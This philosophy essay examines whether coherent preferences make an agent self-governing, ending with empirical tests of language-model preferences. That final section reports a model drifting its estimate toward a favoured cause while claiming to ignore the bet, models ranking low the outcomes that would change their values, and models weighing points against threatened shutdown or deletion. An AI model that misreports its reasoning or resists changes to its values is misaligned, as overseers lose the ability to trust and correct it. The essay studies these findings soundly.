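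Other critics doubt that vague projects need a new theory. The 2016 essay *Do we have Vague Projects?* argues that our interest in avoiding pain is graded rather than vague, and calls it strange to aim at a vague level of sufficiency in a book.

 

If *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) is right, the book's author can ask whether another hour's work would improve the book by more than the article is worth. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that if such projects only produce versions of the heap paradox, they give us no reason to revise utility theory. Portmore (2012), in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, accepts for the sake of argument that what the self-torturer ought to do depends only on how her options compare in satisfying her preferences. He argues that even so, turning the dial might satisfy her preferences better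 than not turning it every time, but at some settings fail another condition for being what she ought to do.

On the decision theorist's view, a good agent needs no intentions beyond her preferences. This explains a lot of successful planning, since Marta would have finished her course if her preferences had been complete. But it doesn't account for means-end coherence. An agent without intentions satisfies that requirement trivially, because she can't intend an end and neglect the means. If she does have intentions, the axioms don't determine whether they fit together. The view also offers little to people with preferential gaps, unless having a gap is itself irrational.

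Marta and the self-torturer do better if they treat whole plans as options. At the start, Marta can compare finishing nursing, finishing carpentry and doing half of each, and half of each is clearly the worst. The self-torturer can likewise reject every plan that ends in agony, though she can't find a best plan, because she would always rather stop one setting later. White (2017) says the most common approach to the puzzle is to adopt a reasonable stopping plan and stick to it, but argues that this approach is incomplete. Its defenders disagree about which plans are reasonable and why she shouldn't revise hers along the way. Marta has the same problem in year 2, when starting carpentry is no worse to her than finishing nursing. She will carry on only if the plan she chose still constrains her, as it would under resolute choice. A plan that constrains her in this way is very much like an intention.

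Even then, plans of this kind don't need means-end coherence as ordinary plans do. A complete plan already lists its means, so Marta can't choose it and leave out registration. People's actual plans are partial, and means-end coherence requires people to fill in the missing means when the time comes.

The account of vague projects keeps that demand but applies it to a whole period. It also shows that an agent can be means-end coherent at every moment and still fail to complete her project. The author may intend to write her book and correctly believe that she doesn't have to intend to work in this particular hour. If she reasons this way every hour, she will never write the book, even though she will never have intended an end without intending a means she believed she needed at the time.

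## Coherent systems that may not govern themselves

Someone else could arrange for an agent's preferences to satisfy every axiom and for its plans to include all the necessary means. In a well-known example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, Beth is a philosopher who gets less done than her dean would like, while her colleague Ann works constantly. Without Beth's knowledge, the dean hires brainwashers who give Beth Ann's values overnight. In the morning she reflects on her life and finds that she wholeheartedly wants to devote it to philosophy. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (Talbert 2009) quotes Mele's description of this as "ersatz self-government", since the dean and his helpers have taken over the direction of Beth's life.

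Suppose Ann's beliefs and intentions fit together and her preferences satisfy the axioms. Beth, who now has Ann's values, may be just as coherent in both ways. If Ann governs herself and Beth doesn't, neither kind of coherence is enough for autonomy in the sense of self-governance.

### Values implanted overnight

Laura Waddell Ekstrom's coherence theory of autonomy seems to imply that Beth does govern herself. It runs roughly as follows:

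1. A person's character consists of the desires and beliefs that she endorses because they meet some standard of goodness.
2. Her central self is the part of her character that fits together.
3. She acts autonomously when she acts on a desire that belongs to her central self.

Ekstrom thinks the attitudes that fit together have the best claim to be the person's own. They tend to last because they support one another, and she will be readiest to defend them and able to act on them without inner conflict. All of this is true of Beth in the morning. Ekstrom could answer that Beth hasn't really evaluated her new desires, but the brainwashers gave her Ann's standards too, and she may apply them as carefully as Ann does. A rule against implanted values would exclude Beth, but then the rule, not coherence, would distinguish her from Ann. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*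 (2002) points out that on strict coherence theories, neither the origin nor the content of a person's higher-order attitudes affects whether she is autonomous.

Requiring coherence over a whole life wouldn't help. John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) notes that brainwashers could condition someone so severely that she goes on developing her life along the lines they set. Christman and Mele therefore both add conditions about a person's past.

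Mele's are mainly conditions for moral responsibility. According to Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, a person doesn't act freely, and isn't morally responsible for what she does, if:

1. For years, her values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing.
2. She was morally responsible for having those values.
3. Manipulators suddenly transformed her values, without her consent and through no fault of hers, so that the action now attracts her.
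4. Because of the change, either she can't bring herself to do otherwise, or she could do so only because of values that the manipulators gave her.

These conditions best fit another of Mele's cases, in which a sweet-natured woman wakes up with the values of a killer called Chuck and a desire to stalk and kill her neighbour. They fit Beth the philosopher less well, because she presumably had some desire to write before the dean interfered. On Mele's 1995 account, autonomy in cases like hers depends on whether the person could get rid of the new values, and as Talbert explains it, Beth isn't autonomous because she can't.

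Mele's account of autonomy rules out a certain kind of past but doesn't require an agent to have any past. He imagines Athena, who magically comes into existence with a full set of beliefs and values, all of which she can shed. If such a being is possible, he sees no reason why she couldn't hold her values autonomously from the start.

In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman instead holds that a person is autonomous with respect to a trait only if reflecting on how it developed wouldn't make her feel deeply alienated from it. Suppose a revolutionary is devoted to her cause only because she was once kidnapped and tortured, which she has forgotten. If she would disavow the cause on finding out, her autonomy is in question. But someone who thinks her parents were too strict can still accept how she turned out, and so meet the condition.

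If we told Beth about the dean, she might be furious with him and still love her work. Christman also requires that the reflection not result from distorting factors that guarantee its outcome, such as intimidation or an education that severely limits the chance to ask questions. Beth's new values could count as such a factor because she judges them by standards that came with them, though everyone judges their own values by standards they got from somewhere.

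Talbert makes the same objection to Mele by looking at how Chuck became a killer. When he was young, Chuck felt guilty about torturing animals, so he deliberately trained himself to do it wholeheartedly. He seems responsible for his values in a way that the victim who was turned into his duplicate isn't. But Talbert argues that for this project to appeal to him, Chuck must already have had the beginnings of a killer's values, which he didn't choose. If he did choose them, we could ask why that choice appealed to him. Talbert concludes that values belong to a person if they guide her judgements in the normal way, wherever they came from, and that other people can reasonably blame her for acting on them. Some incompatibilists start from the same similarity between Chuck and the victim and conclude that nobody governs herself if outside causes fully determine what she does.

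Talbert's argument is strong against anyone who thinks people must create themselves, but weaker against Mele, who only excludes one way of losing one's values. A country can be independent without having invented its laws from nothing, but it loses its independence if a foreign power replaces them overnight. But Mele's conditions don't cover someone controlled by manipulators from birth, because she had no earlier values to replace. Mele faces a similar difficulty with Mike, a little rascal whom manipulators make kind while he sleeps. Mele doubts that Mike is responsible for being kind the next day, but concedes that his four conditions don't explain why.

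The disagreement about Beth becomes smaller if we separate governing oneself at a time from governing oneself over time. In the morning, Beth has a standpoint that guides what she does. As Talbert says, it would be strange if she lived like this for ten years without ever deserving praise or blame. But nothing in her old standpoint led to the new one. Over any period that includes that night, the dean decided how her life would go, and her coherence the next morning can't change that. So her case counts most clearly against the view that coherence is sufficient for self-governance over time.

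### Preferences adapted to oppression

People who adapt to oppression usually change too slowly for anyone to say when they lost their earlier values. Suppose Ruth wants to be a doctor, but no woman in her country may study medicine. Over the years her ambition fades without her noticing, until she prefers running a household to any other life and feels no conflict about it. In *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster argued that this kind of unconscious adaptation undermines autonomy.

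Ruth's preferences may satisfy all the axioms. A utility function based on them would imply that the ban does not make her worse off, because she now has what she ranks highest.

Changing one's preferences to suit one's options isn't always a loss of autonomy. A runner with a ruined knee might deliberately learn to love swimming, an example of what philosophers call character planning. She chose to change her preference and knows why it changed, whereas Ruth doesn't know why she stopped wanting to practise medicine. One explanation of the difference is that Ruth couldn't notice how her preference was forming, so she had no chance to decide whether to adopt it.

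Christman's condition suggests that the woman's contentment is poor evidence that she governs herself if she would disown her preference on learning that she has it only because the medical schools excluded women. The case is harder if she would keep it, because the same upbringing may have shaped how she reflects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one response, on which a point of view isn't truly a person's own unless she respects herself and trusts her ability to set ends. Other people can prevent her from governing herself by preventing her from developing these attitudes.

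With such conditions, we risk overruling a woman who knows exactly how she came to want a domestic life and still wants it. *Autonomy and Personal History* argues that for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices to be formed that way. This is persuasive about a nun who joins a strict order because she wants to obey. But Ruth never chose the process that changed her. Her case bears on what makes a standpoint someone's own, which coherence alone doesn't settle.

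### Markets, groups and the boundaries of an agent

Ann, Beth and Ruth are each clearly one person, but a market is made up of several people. John Wentworth, who helped prove the theorem about the robot in the building, thinks that markets can resist exploitation without being agents in the decision-theoretic sense. Suppose Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms, and their market accepts an outside offer only if it leaves neither of them worse off. If both have transitive preferences, nobody can money-pump the market, because no series of accepted offers can make either of them worse off. But Alice and Bob may miss free gains.

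| Offer | Alice | Bob |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Loses 1 pepper | Gains 2 mushrooms |
| Second | Gains 3 peppers | Loses 2 mushrooms |
| Both together | Gains 2 peppers | No change |

Alice blocks the first offer and Bob blocks the second, so they miss out on two free peppers. One could reply that sensible traders would accept both offers, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper. If they can rely on each other to make such deals, they will behave much more like a single agent with preferences about who gets what. Wentworth's point still applies to actual markets, where people often coordinate badly.

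Wentworth also suspects that the people who trade in a market are themselves more like markets than agents. The fruit collector, which has no preference between two bundles if one has more apples and the other more bananas, shows why we can't tell from preferences alone. A committee of two would have the same preferences if one member wanted apples, the other wanted bananas, and each had a veto. So we could describe the collector as one agent with incomplete preferences or as two agents with complete preferences.

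The axioms don't help us choose, because we can apply them only after deciding which preferences belong to the same agent. If Alice prefers tea to coffee and Bob prefers the reverse, neither is incoherent, but one person who had both preferences at once would be. We can also remove incoherence by dividing an agent up. If we assign the coffee drinker's preference for three lumps over one to a first agent and her other two preferences to a second, neither agent has cyclic preferences. To say that she is incoherent, we need a reason other than the axioms to treat her as a single agent.

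In *The Bounds of Agency*, Rovane holds that someone is a single person because of a commitment to achieve overall rational unity within one point of view. The coffee drinker is one agent because she is committed to sorting out her preferences, even if she never manages to. Two strangers whose preferences happen to agree perfectly are still two agents, because neither is committed to reconciling her attitudes with the other's. Rovane infers that several human beings could form one person, and that one human being could contain several.

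On Rovane's view, a commitment to coherence determines where one agent ends and another begins, whether or not the agent achieves coherence. Someone might object that a commitment can't create an agent, because only an agent can make a commitment. Rovane can answer that an agent is just a set of suitably related thoughts, which can become more unified without a separate agent to unify them. Her view is plausible for people who deliberate, but a squirrel seems to be one agent without being committed to coherence.

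Christian List and Philip Pettit also think that groups can be agents. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) quotes their aim to show that groups are "unified rational agents over and above their individual members". A group may have to disagree with its members to be coherent. Suppose a charity's three trustees agree that it should open a shelter if and only if there is both a need and enough money.

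| | Is there a need? | Is there enough money? | Should it open? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First trustee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second trustee | Yes | No | No |
| Third trustee | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each trustee's own answers are consistent. To become consistent, the charity must overrule the majority on at least one question. If it opens the shelter, it acts on a conclusion that two of its three trustees reject.

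List and Pettit nevertheless treat each human being as a single natural person, and they call the idea of separate autonomous voices within one person "little short of comic". Rovane thinks this position is unstable. She argues that when a group achieves rational unity, its members usually lose some of their own, because part of their thinking now belongs to the group. But the second trustee can help to open the shelter while still believing that the charity can't afford it. She can explain this from a single point of view, since she thinks trustees should carry out decisions they voted against. So it is more natural to say that she remains a single agent who is also part of a group agent.

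*A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* defends a moderate account that leaves out the more ambitious claims of Korsgaard and Velleman, and we can't infer self-governance from group agency. If a rich donor told the charity how to answer every question, the charity might never contradict itself, but the donor would be running it. The market and charity examples mainly bear on what makes a set of attitudes belong to a single agent, which we have to answer before we can ask whether the agent governs itself.

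### Goals set by a designer

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems lack autonomy. A central part of their argument can be put like this:

1. An autonomous agent sets its own goals, and can critically reflect on its values and revise them.
2. The goals and values of current AI systems come from their designers, through programming, training data and feedback.
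3. Current AI systems can't critically revise what their designers have given them.
4. So current AI systems aren't autonomous.

Some accounts of autonomy also require a real choice among valuable options, and attitudes such as self-respect. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a man trapped in a pit who can decide only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. His choices are too limited for him to direct his life. Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people shaped by severely oppressive socialization, because both act on values that others imposed.

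If the second premise were enough on its own, human beings wouldn't be autonomous either, since nobody chooses her first values and parents often have definite plans for their children. So the argument has to depend on the third premise. Most people can question what they learned from their parents a piece at a time, even though they use other inherited values to do it, so the argument wouldn't rule out their autonomy merely because of their upbringing. Ruth may be unable to question her adapted preference, in which case the argument would imply that she isn't autonomous in that part of her life.

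The comparison also suggests that a goal's origin matters less than its place in the agent's thinking. Mele's Athena could hold her values autonomously although she had no part in forming them. Even if an engineer had designed her, she could still reflect on her values and give them up. A designer who restored her old values whenever she changed them would threaten her autonomy much more. When Mogensen asks in *Once More Without Feeling* what would make a hypothetical agent called Artemis autonomous, he likewise begins with the ability to determine one's behaviour by rational reflection.

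Whether an AI system is autonomous therefore depends partly on what it can do, so the third premise could become false. Formosa and colleagues describe current systems as static, reactive and unable to adapt to new contexts. That description poorly fits systems that carry out long tasks and change their plans as results come in. But a system that changes its plans to reach a fixed goal may still be unable to question the goal, just as a chess program may adapt well to its opponent's moves without being able to ask whether winning matters.

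Formosa and his co-authors also deny that current AI systems have even basic agency, though they grant it to a bacterium because it adjusts its behaviour to survive. But a bacterium can't revise its goal either, and it isn't obvious why a goal that comes from natural selection should be more the agent's own than one that comes from an engineer. The argument from designed goals is therefore much better as an argument about self-governance than about basic agency.

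### Acting without full coherence

Coherence might be necessary for self-governance even if it isn't sufficient. Frankfurt and the philosopher Gary Watson both hold that some inner conflicts make an action less autonomous. *Autonomy and Personal Integration* (2005) starts from this idea and examines which conflicts do. Frankfurt's early theory is concerned with conflicts between levels of desire and Watson's with conflicts between reason and appetite, so neither implies that every inner conflict makes an action less autonomous.

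Sally, who is torn between philosophy and Silicon Valley, lacks complete preferences but can still govern herself when she picks a career. Christman thinks that some inner tension is inevitable and perhaps healthy, and that a person can accept it with irony without wanting to disown part of herself. In setting out his conditions for autonomy in 1991, he found the usual requirements that preferences be complete, transitive and continuous too strict, since most people have never ranked everything they might want. He instead required transitive desires and beliefs without obvious inconsistencies. Ambivalence therefore counts against the claim that self-governance requires full expected-utility coherence, but not against a weaker requirement.

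Removing a conflict can even make someone less self-governing. In Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, Jude loves his cousin Sue, but he is married and has had a strict Christian upbringing, so he tells himself that he feels only a friend's concern. Christman uses this example to show that reflection can misrepresent what a person cares about. If Jude had managed to suppress his love, he would have been more coherent, but his upbringing would have had even more control over his life. Similarly, if Ruth had kept some of her old ambition, her discontent might have led her to question what she had been taught.

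Young children are much less coherent than Jude or Sally. A small boy may want both to stay in the bath and to hear the story he can have only when he gets out. Mele says that children act intentionally before they are morally responsible for anything, and that they have no long-standing system of values. Michael McKenna's *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism* accordingly proposes a theory of responsibility for toddlers that ignores their history, and a historical requirement for developed agents. But a child who helps a playmate find his shoes may care about him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Agnieszka Jaworska holds that caring is a sufficient basis for having a self, because it organizes a person's separate emotions. On this view, the child has the beginnings of a standpoint well before he has consistent plans.

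An animal can pursue a goal with very little coherence. Formosa and colleagues mention a bear that steals food from campers. It acts with a purpose and responds to its surroundings, but nobody thinks it deserves blame. It probably has no view about what it ought to do, and there is no reason to expect it to have a complete ranking of gambles over different foods. Its hunger and the smell of the food only need to guide its movements well enough to get it to the tent. This example doesn't show how much coherence a person needs to govern her life.

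## Tests of coherence in language models

The bear is an agent, although nobody expects it to have a complete ranking of anything. Researchers have found detailed rankings in the choices of language models, the AI systems that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, but it is less clear that these models are agents. Some researchers infer from the rankings that the models have values of their own. To support that inference, they need to show that a model is an agent with goals, and not only that a utility function fits its choices.

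### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first, and counted the answers. They used 500 outcomes and concentrated on the pairs they expected to be most informative.

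From these counts they estimated utilities with a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 1, a free book has 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(0.6), so the model should choose the parrot about 73 per cent of the time. The researchers looked for the averages and variances that best matched the answers, then checked them against comparisons they had set aside.

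As the models got larger, these predictions became more accurate and the models' valuations of gambles came closer to expected utility. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle. When asked an open question, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, these models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

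This is better evidence of goals than the utility function for the twitching creature, which couldn't predict anything new. Still, a good fit can be very cheap. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that a language model gives every possible next word a score u and selects word i with probability

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(uⱼ/τ),

where τ is a setting that controls how much chance enters the selection. Economists use the same formula for someone who maximizes utility plus a random disturbance. So whatever scores a model gives to "A" and "B" in a single question, we can call them utilities. We learn something only if the scores stay stable when we change things that shouldn't matter.

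Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose among investments. The models' rankings were almost perfectly transitive, and they turned down investments with lower returns and higher risk. But moving an option to another place on the list could change how much a model valued it, and adding a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly a model preferred one of the other two.

Forced choices also make preferential gaps look like indifference, as happened with the egg and the album. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let models give neutral answers or abstain when stating their values. When the researchers excluded these weak preferences, the remaining stated preferences matched the models' forced choices in particular situations much better. But when the models could abstain in those situations too, they were neutral so often that the correlation between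 their stated values and their choices fell to around zero or below. Larger models answer more decisively, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign of completeness, but some of that decisiveness may come from the questionnaire's forced-choice format.

### Preferences among improved options

A ranking that belongs to a coherent set of values should extend to new options. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by making outcomes from the 2025 study gradually better or worse. For example, if the original outcome is that a patient gets some relief from chronic pain, three worse versions could go down to very slight relief and three better ones up to a complete cure. Ajayi and her co-authors made 100 of these seven-step ladders and had models compare every step with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose a better step over any given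 statement at least as often as it chooses a worse step over that statement.

Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5 per cent of these series never fell from one step to the next, with a range of 10.1 to 80.1 per cent. Yet when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. A model might therefore prefer a cure to partial relief, and partial relief to a new library, but the library to a cure. This is consistent with the low rate of cycles in the 2025 study, because reversals are more likely between neighbouring steps of a ladder, which are closer together than three outcomes picked at random usually are.

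The percentages are only a rough guide, because a series fails if it dips once, however slightly, but passes if it stays flat. A model could therefore get a perfect score by ignoring the improvements altogether. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, and its average curve was notably flat. The model with the lowest score had not had the usual further training. The researchers measured its answers as exact probabilities, so even a tiny dip counted, but its choices still closely followed a rising trend.

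Some reversals may also come from preferential gaps rather than cycles. Someone who has a gap between two options but must choose anyway may pick one, then reject it after it has been slightly improved. The models did worst on religion and personal freedom and best on outcomes about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in the text they learned from. People also find religion and freedom hard to weigh against other goods, so gaps would be unsurprising there.

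Larger models were not reliably more coherent. Letting a model reason before it answered helped more, at least in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, where it raised the smallest model's score from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent and the largest model's from 41.3 to 58.6. But reasoning lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score from 79.5 to 70.7.

### Whether preferred outcomes motivate

Even a perfectly coherent ranking might affect only further choices between "A" and "B". Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the 2025 procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals, and enacting policies. On average, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the comparisons not used in the fitting.

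They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For every task, a model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models, which were not told about the outcomes, judged which entry was better. Zhou and Ackerman compared other pairs of prompts in the same way.

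| Difference between the prompts | How often the judges preferred the first entry | Clear improvements, out of 28 combinations of model and task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-ranked outcome, against low-ranked | 51.2% | 0 |
| Plea for effort, against none | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 |

The models didn't write detectably better essays when the prize was an outcome they preferred. They weren't already doing their best regardless of the prize, because a plea for effort improved their work. If even the low-ranked outcomes were good enough to deserve full effort, the models should have written better for a high-ranked outcome than for no outcome at all, but they didn't, even when 1,000 lives were at stake. Preferred outcomes still made no detectable difference when the differences in utility were bigger or when the models could reason before writing.

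The models did respond to one kind of consequence. When winning would fund something harmful, the judges preferred the models' work to work written with no stated consequence only 40.5 per cent of the time. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so this doesn't show that a model's own ranking affected its work.

These rankings are therefore more like wishes than intentions, since wishing for something doesn't commit anyone to taking the means to it. But an agent that maximized expected utility according to the fitted utilities, and believed that better work was more likely to win, would have worked harder for an outcome it valued, unless it minded the effort more than it valued the outcome. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models, so their result may not hold for all of those.

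In an earlier experiment, reported in *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) offered eight models trade-offs that affected the models themselves. Each model picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In most versions, picking 3 also brought a threat, such as shutdown, deletion or closer human oversight, with a severity from 0 to 10. In another, picking 2 earned the model free time. The researchers ran each version 50 times at every level and checked whether choices shifted in an orderly way as the stakes rose.

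| Behaviour | Combinations of model and consequence, out of 48 |
| --- | --- |
| Gradual shift | 1 |
| Shift at a threshold | 4 |
| Weak trade-off | 17 |
| No detectable trade-off | 26 |

Mikaelson and colleagues count the first five as meaningfully coherent and conclude that current models lack unified preferences. But a model can be coherent without making a trade-off. The prompt set maximizing points as the goal, so a model that always picked 3 may just have followed its instructions. Claude Opus 4.1 picked 3 however severe the threatened shutdown was, but stopped picking it when there was any risk of deletion. A single ranking could explain both responses. The 22 combinations in which choices shifted irregularly are better evidence of incoherence. Two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini Pro 1.5, account for 12 of the 26 combinations with no trade-off.

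Other experiments have found preferences that do affect behaviour. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. When one option was twice as long as the other, models picked the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as alphabetizing words, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors, even when the amount of text was the same. More capable models also had fewer cycles when choosing which questions to answer. That trend weakened when the researchers excluded models with a strong bias toward the first or second option, and a similar trend for workplace tasks mostly disappeared. Wang and colleagues prefer to include those models, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for measuring how coherent the choices are, but we can learn little about a model's values from a habit of answering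 "A".

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences affected answers that were supposed to be neutral. They asked models to estimate the number of spots on all the giraffes in the world. The prompt added that the user had a bet with a friend and would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models shifted their estimates toward the side that benefited the good cause. In one run with Claude Opus 4.6, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. A summary of its reasoning starts at 54 million and goes down through 48 and 41 to 36 million, with repeated statements that the model is ignoring the bet.

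Taken at face value, those assurances mean the model was doing something it judged it shouldn't do, which looks like akrasia, though they might not express any judgement that could have guided the estimate. Betley and colleagues also infer many of the models' values from the behaviour those values are meant to explain. Their experiment on leisure activities avoids this problem because they first asked models which activities they preferred, then separately asked them to choose at random between two activities for a user. In several models, the stated preferences predicted the supposedly random choices.

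A model's estimate directly decides where the donation goes, whereas a better essay in the writing competition only improves its chance of winning. An exploratory test suggests that this difference isn't the whole explanation, because models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Measured preferences can also change between settings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' answers to standard questionnaires implied more concern for a partner's payoff and for the environment than their choices in strategic games did. So a fitted utility function may describe something that motivates a model, but we have to check this for each kind of preference and behaviour.

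### Whether coherence comes with goals

Why would a ranking that predicts one sort of choice so well have so little effect on another? The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, offers a way to think about this. His argument, which he summarized in 2026, runs roughly as follows:

1. If having goals and beliefs is a matter of showing a certain pattern in behaviour, as Dennett thought, then a system has them only if its behaviour is fairly coherent.
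2. If goals and beliefs are real internal states, a system could have many of them without their fitting together.
3. A system whose goals don't fit together will undermine with one action what it achieves with another.
4. So an account of agency based on real internal states should include mechanisms that make them cohere.

In *Representation and Agency*, the 2026 summary, Shea gives the example of someone at a buffet who wants to eat but also wants his friends to think well of him. If he held back one moment and gorged himself the next, he would achieve little of either goal, however cleverly he pursued each. He has to weigh the goals against each other in a fairly stable way. Shea thinks mechanisms for doing this become more important as a system's ways of pursuing goals become more complex, and that a system is more of an agent the more sophisticated these mechanisms are.

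The last step doesn't require a separate mechanism for coherence. Kolodny suggested that people are coherent mainly because they respond to reasons, and Shea allows that engineers might produce coherence through training as well as design. Shea's requirement is far weaker than the axioms of expected utility. Like the squirrel, the man at the buffet has to avoid defeating his own goals, but he doesn't need a complete ranking of meals and friendships.

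Shea's distinction helps explain what the fitted utilities leave out, since information can be present in a system without controlling what it does. Mazeika and colleagues could predict the utilities from activity inside the models, which someone who believes in real internal states might take as evidence that the utilities are there. Zhou and Ackerman's results, though, suggest that these rankings don't control how well models write. We would also need to find something that makes each of a model's choices depend on the others. Reasoning might do this within a conversation, but in the ladder experiment each question came separately, so a model could reason about the two options but couldn't check its answer against earlier ones.

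### Goals and the observer's description

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is an objective fact about whether a system is goal-directed. They argue that a measure of goal-directedness only shows how well a formal model fits a system, and that the fit depends on how an observer has described the goal. They mainly criticize the method in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which measures how well a supposed goal predicts what an agent does. If a mouse is looking for cheese in a maze that contains none, every route is equally good, so we can't distinguish searching from wandering. If there is cheese, the mouse may want this piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, a tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin.

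Looking inside the system doesn't remove the difficulty. Researchers can train a program to recognize the internal states of goal-directed systems, but they must first decide which systems count as examples and how precisely to specify their goals.

This is a convincing argument that behaviour never singles out one description of a goal, but some descriptions can still be better than others. We could describe one of Zhou and Ackerman's models as wanting to save 1,000 people, or as tending to select the option that saves 1,000 people when asked to choose. Both descriptions fit its forced choices, but only the second fits its essays. An observer has to propose the descriptions, but experiments can rule some out. Shea's view and the pattern-based view are both compatible with this, even if they differ on whether the remaining description refers to a real internal state.

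### A standpoint of its own

None of these experiments tests whether a model has a standpoint of its own. Frankfurt looked for a person's standpoint in how she regards her own desires, and one result from the 2025 study seems close to this. Mazeika and colleagues included outcomes in which a model's preference between two things would later reverse. Larger models tended to rank these outcomes lower when the preference was strong, as if they preferred to keep their values. But this ranking also came from forced choices. It would count as part of a standpoint only if it guided what a model does when something actually threatens its values, and the writing experiment shows why we can't assume that it would.

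Coherence tests also can't show whose values a model has. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to adopt attitudes to risk that they specified, and its choices closely matched those targets. Such a model might pass every test of transitivity, just as Beth might after the dean had her brainwashed. To find out whether the model governs itself, we would need to know whether it can question the attitude it was given and act on its conclusion.

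Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that predicting words can't reliably produce coherent choices. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether A is true, 0.4 when asked about B, and 0.8 when asked whether at least one of them is. If it always outputs the more likely word, it will deny A, deny B, and affirm that at least one of them is true. Goldstein argues that a model's preferences become cyclic in the same way when it answers separate prompts. He assumes that the model's probabilities reflect what the sentences mean and that it is uncertain about the answers. The low rate of cycles in the largest models suggests that the problem may seldom appear in practice.

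Goldstein notes that a model can avoid these conflicts within one conversation because its earlier answers are part of the text it is continuing. He therefore distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context, which would last only as long as the conversation. Researchers, however, fit utilities to answers from thousands of separate prompts. If any agent involved exists only within a single context, the fitted ranking may not be any such agent's standpoint, just as the majority's answers about the shelter weren't any one trustee's.
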